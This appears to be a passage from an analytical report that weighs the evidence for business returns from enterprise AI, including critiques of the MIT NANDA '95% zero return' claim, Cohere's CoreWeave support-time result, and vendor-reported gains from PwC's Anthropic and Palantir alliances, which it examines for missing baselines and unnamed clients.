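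The researchers acknowledged other limits. Companies that choose partners may differ from other companies in skill or appetite for risk, and the interviewees judged their own projects. The comparison was also uneven because it compared outside tools that could learn and suited the client with in-house tools of every kind. The researchers had too little data to give a figure for projects that a client's team developed jointly with a supplier. Many North projects would probably be of this kind, with PwC also taking part.

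The report became famous for a different number, its claim that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, the analyst R. Scott Raynovich (2025) attacked it as clickbait and quoted Kevin Werbach, a Wharton business school professor, who could find no support for the 95% and called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report. Werbach pointed out that the nearest figure, the 5% success rate, covered only custom tools with a "marked and sustained" effect, so tools that fell short of this could still have brought some return. BigDATAwire made the same objection. Marketing AI Institute quoted a stricter definition of success, requiring measurable targets and a return measured after deployment, so it is uncertain which definition the researchers applied.

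Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, noted that NANDA could benefit if companies blamed current methods for failed pilots and turned to agents built on its standards, though he saw no sign that this had skewed the survey. He also wrote that in-house projects succeeded "only one-third as often" as bought tools, but the MIT report's figures imply half as often.

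Raynovich offered his own database of more than 130 companies that reported gains from AI, though he admitted that it selects for success. The database shows that some companies benefit, but not what share of projects succeed or whether a partner helps.

Since then, companies have become more willing to build their own tools. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents, and nearly half of the high performers, said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI coding agents. Lieven Van der Veken, a senior partner at McKinsey, wrote that many leaders used to assume they needed an outside partner to move quickly and now ask what they need to build AI tools themselves. Any advantage that partners had in early 2025 may well have shrunk, though this does not prove that in-house projects succeed more often.

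PwC could provide better evidence from its own records. A client should ask how many AI pilots the firm started in a given year, with any supplier, and how many were in production twelve months later. A list of successes without the number of attempts has the same weakness as Raynovich's database.

### Results that the suppliers claim

Cohere's most detailed published result for North comes from CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI. Cohere (2026) reported that CoreWeave put North into production in its customer support within 90 days. When a customer reports a fault, North collects the background from CoreWeave's systems, an engineer checks it, and a second agent suggests a solution from old cases. The average time to resolve a problem fell from 4–8 days to 2–5 days.

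If the midpoints of those ranges are a fair summary, that is a drop from 6 days to 3.5, or about 42%. The result is useful because the client is named, its staff speak on the record, and North ran in CoreWeave's own data centres. But Cohere credited "improved internal procedures coupled with North automation", and without a comparison group nobody can separate their effects. Customer satisfaction scores of 4.9 to 5.0 "continued" after the change, so they are not evidence of improvement. Cohere gave no figures for cost or staffing.

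CoreWeave is also an unusual client. It has plenty of engineers and its own GPUs, and it worked with Cohere without a consultancy. It is Cohere's supplier as well, since Cohere trained models for North on its machines, according to CoreWeave's *Cohere Accelerates Training of North, Agentic AI for Enterprise*. Each company therefore has a reason to speak well of the other.

RBC and Bell, two of North's first users, would be more informative examples for PwC's clients because both are large Canadian companies in regulated industries. In August 2026, neither was among the seven customer stories on Cohere's website. Apart from CoreWeave's, the stories were mostly about software companies that had put Cohere's models into their own products. One of them, the legal software company Draftwise, improved the quality of its search results by 30%, which measures the product's performance rather than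 any effect on profit.

PwC has published more striking numbers from its other alliances. Its work with Anthropic cut the time an insurer needed for underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price) from ten weeks to ten days. PwC (2026) also stated that clients were reporting delivery improvements of "up to 70%". For its Palantir alliance, PwC (2026) listed gains at a food manufacturer, a grocer and a car rental company.

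| Claimed result | Who published it | Compared with what | Client named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support problems solved in 2–5 days | Cohere, with CoreWeave | 4–8 days before North and new procedures | Yes |
| Underwriting in ten days | PwC and Anthropic | Ten weeks before; no method given | No |
| Delivery improved by "up to 70%" | PwC and Anthropic, citing clients | Not stated | No |
| Supply chain efficiency up by as much as 10% | PwC and Palantir | Not stated | No |
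| Sales forecasts 90–95% accurate | PwC and Palantir | No earlier figure | No |
| 40% fewer rental cars out of service | PwC and Palantir | Presumably the earlier number | No |

The underwriting result could be very valuable. PwC said the faster process let the insurer offer kinds of cover that had not been profitable before, which would mean new revenue, but it published no revenue figure. A faster process also does not necessarily mean less work for underwriters, because an application may spend nine of its ten weeks waiting in queues. Clearing the queues would please customers without saving the underwriters any time, and the insurer might have managed it without AI. Faster decisions can also be worse, and an insurer may not find out for years, when the claims arrive.

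"Up to" makes a figure almost impossible to check. If one client improved by 70% and nine others by 5%, the claim would be true, although the average improvement would be 11.5%. The forecasting figure lacks a baseline. Reaching 90% accuracy would be a large improvement for a grocer that started at 60%, but a very small one for a grocer that started at 89%.

The car rental result is the most directly tied to revenue, because a car earns nothing while it is in the workshop. PwC and Palantir also advertised a platform for mergers, which they said they had designed to make deals up to 50% faster and cut one-time transaction costs by up to 45%. These figures are targets rather than results.

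Advocate Health, the one client named in the Anthropic announcement, was still working towards full deployment in May 2026 and reported no gains. Clients often refuse to let a consultancy name them, for good commercial reasons. But an unnamed client cannot contradict the firm that describes its results, so a careful buyer should ask to speak privately with one of these clients.

Cohere's earlier consulting deals provide even less evidence. Ben Ellencweig of McKinsey told Hemmadi in 2024 that the shopping assistant for the unnamed luxury retailer increased sales and gave shop staff more time for customers, but he gave no figures.

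The alliance between PwC and Cohere still has no named client and no published results, though two months would have been too short to produce results. Challapally and colleagues found that the fastest mid-sized companies took about 90 days to go from a pilot to full use, while large ones took nine months or more. At that pace, a large client that began a pilot in October 2026 would have North in full use no earlier than July 2027, and would then need several more months of accounts to tell whether it had saved money.
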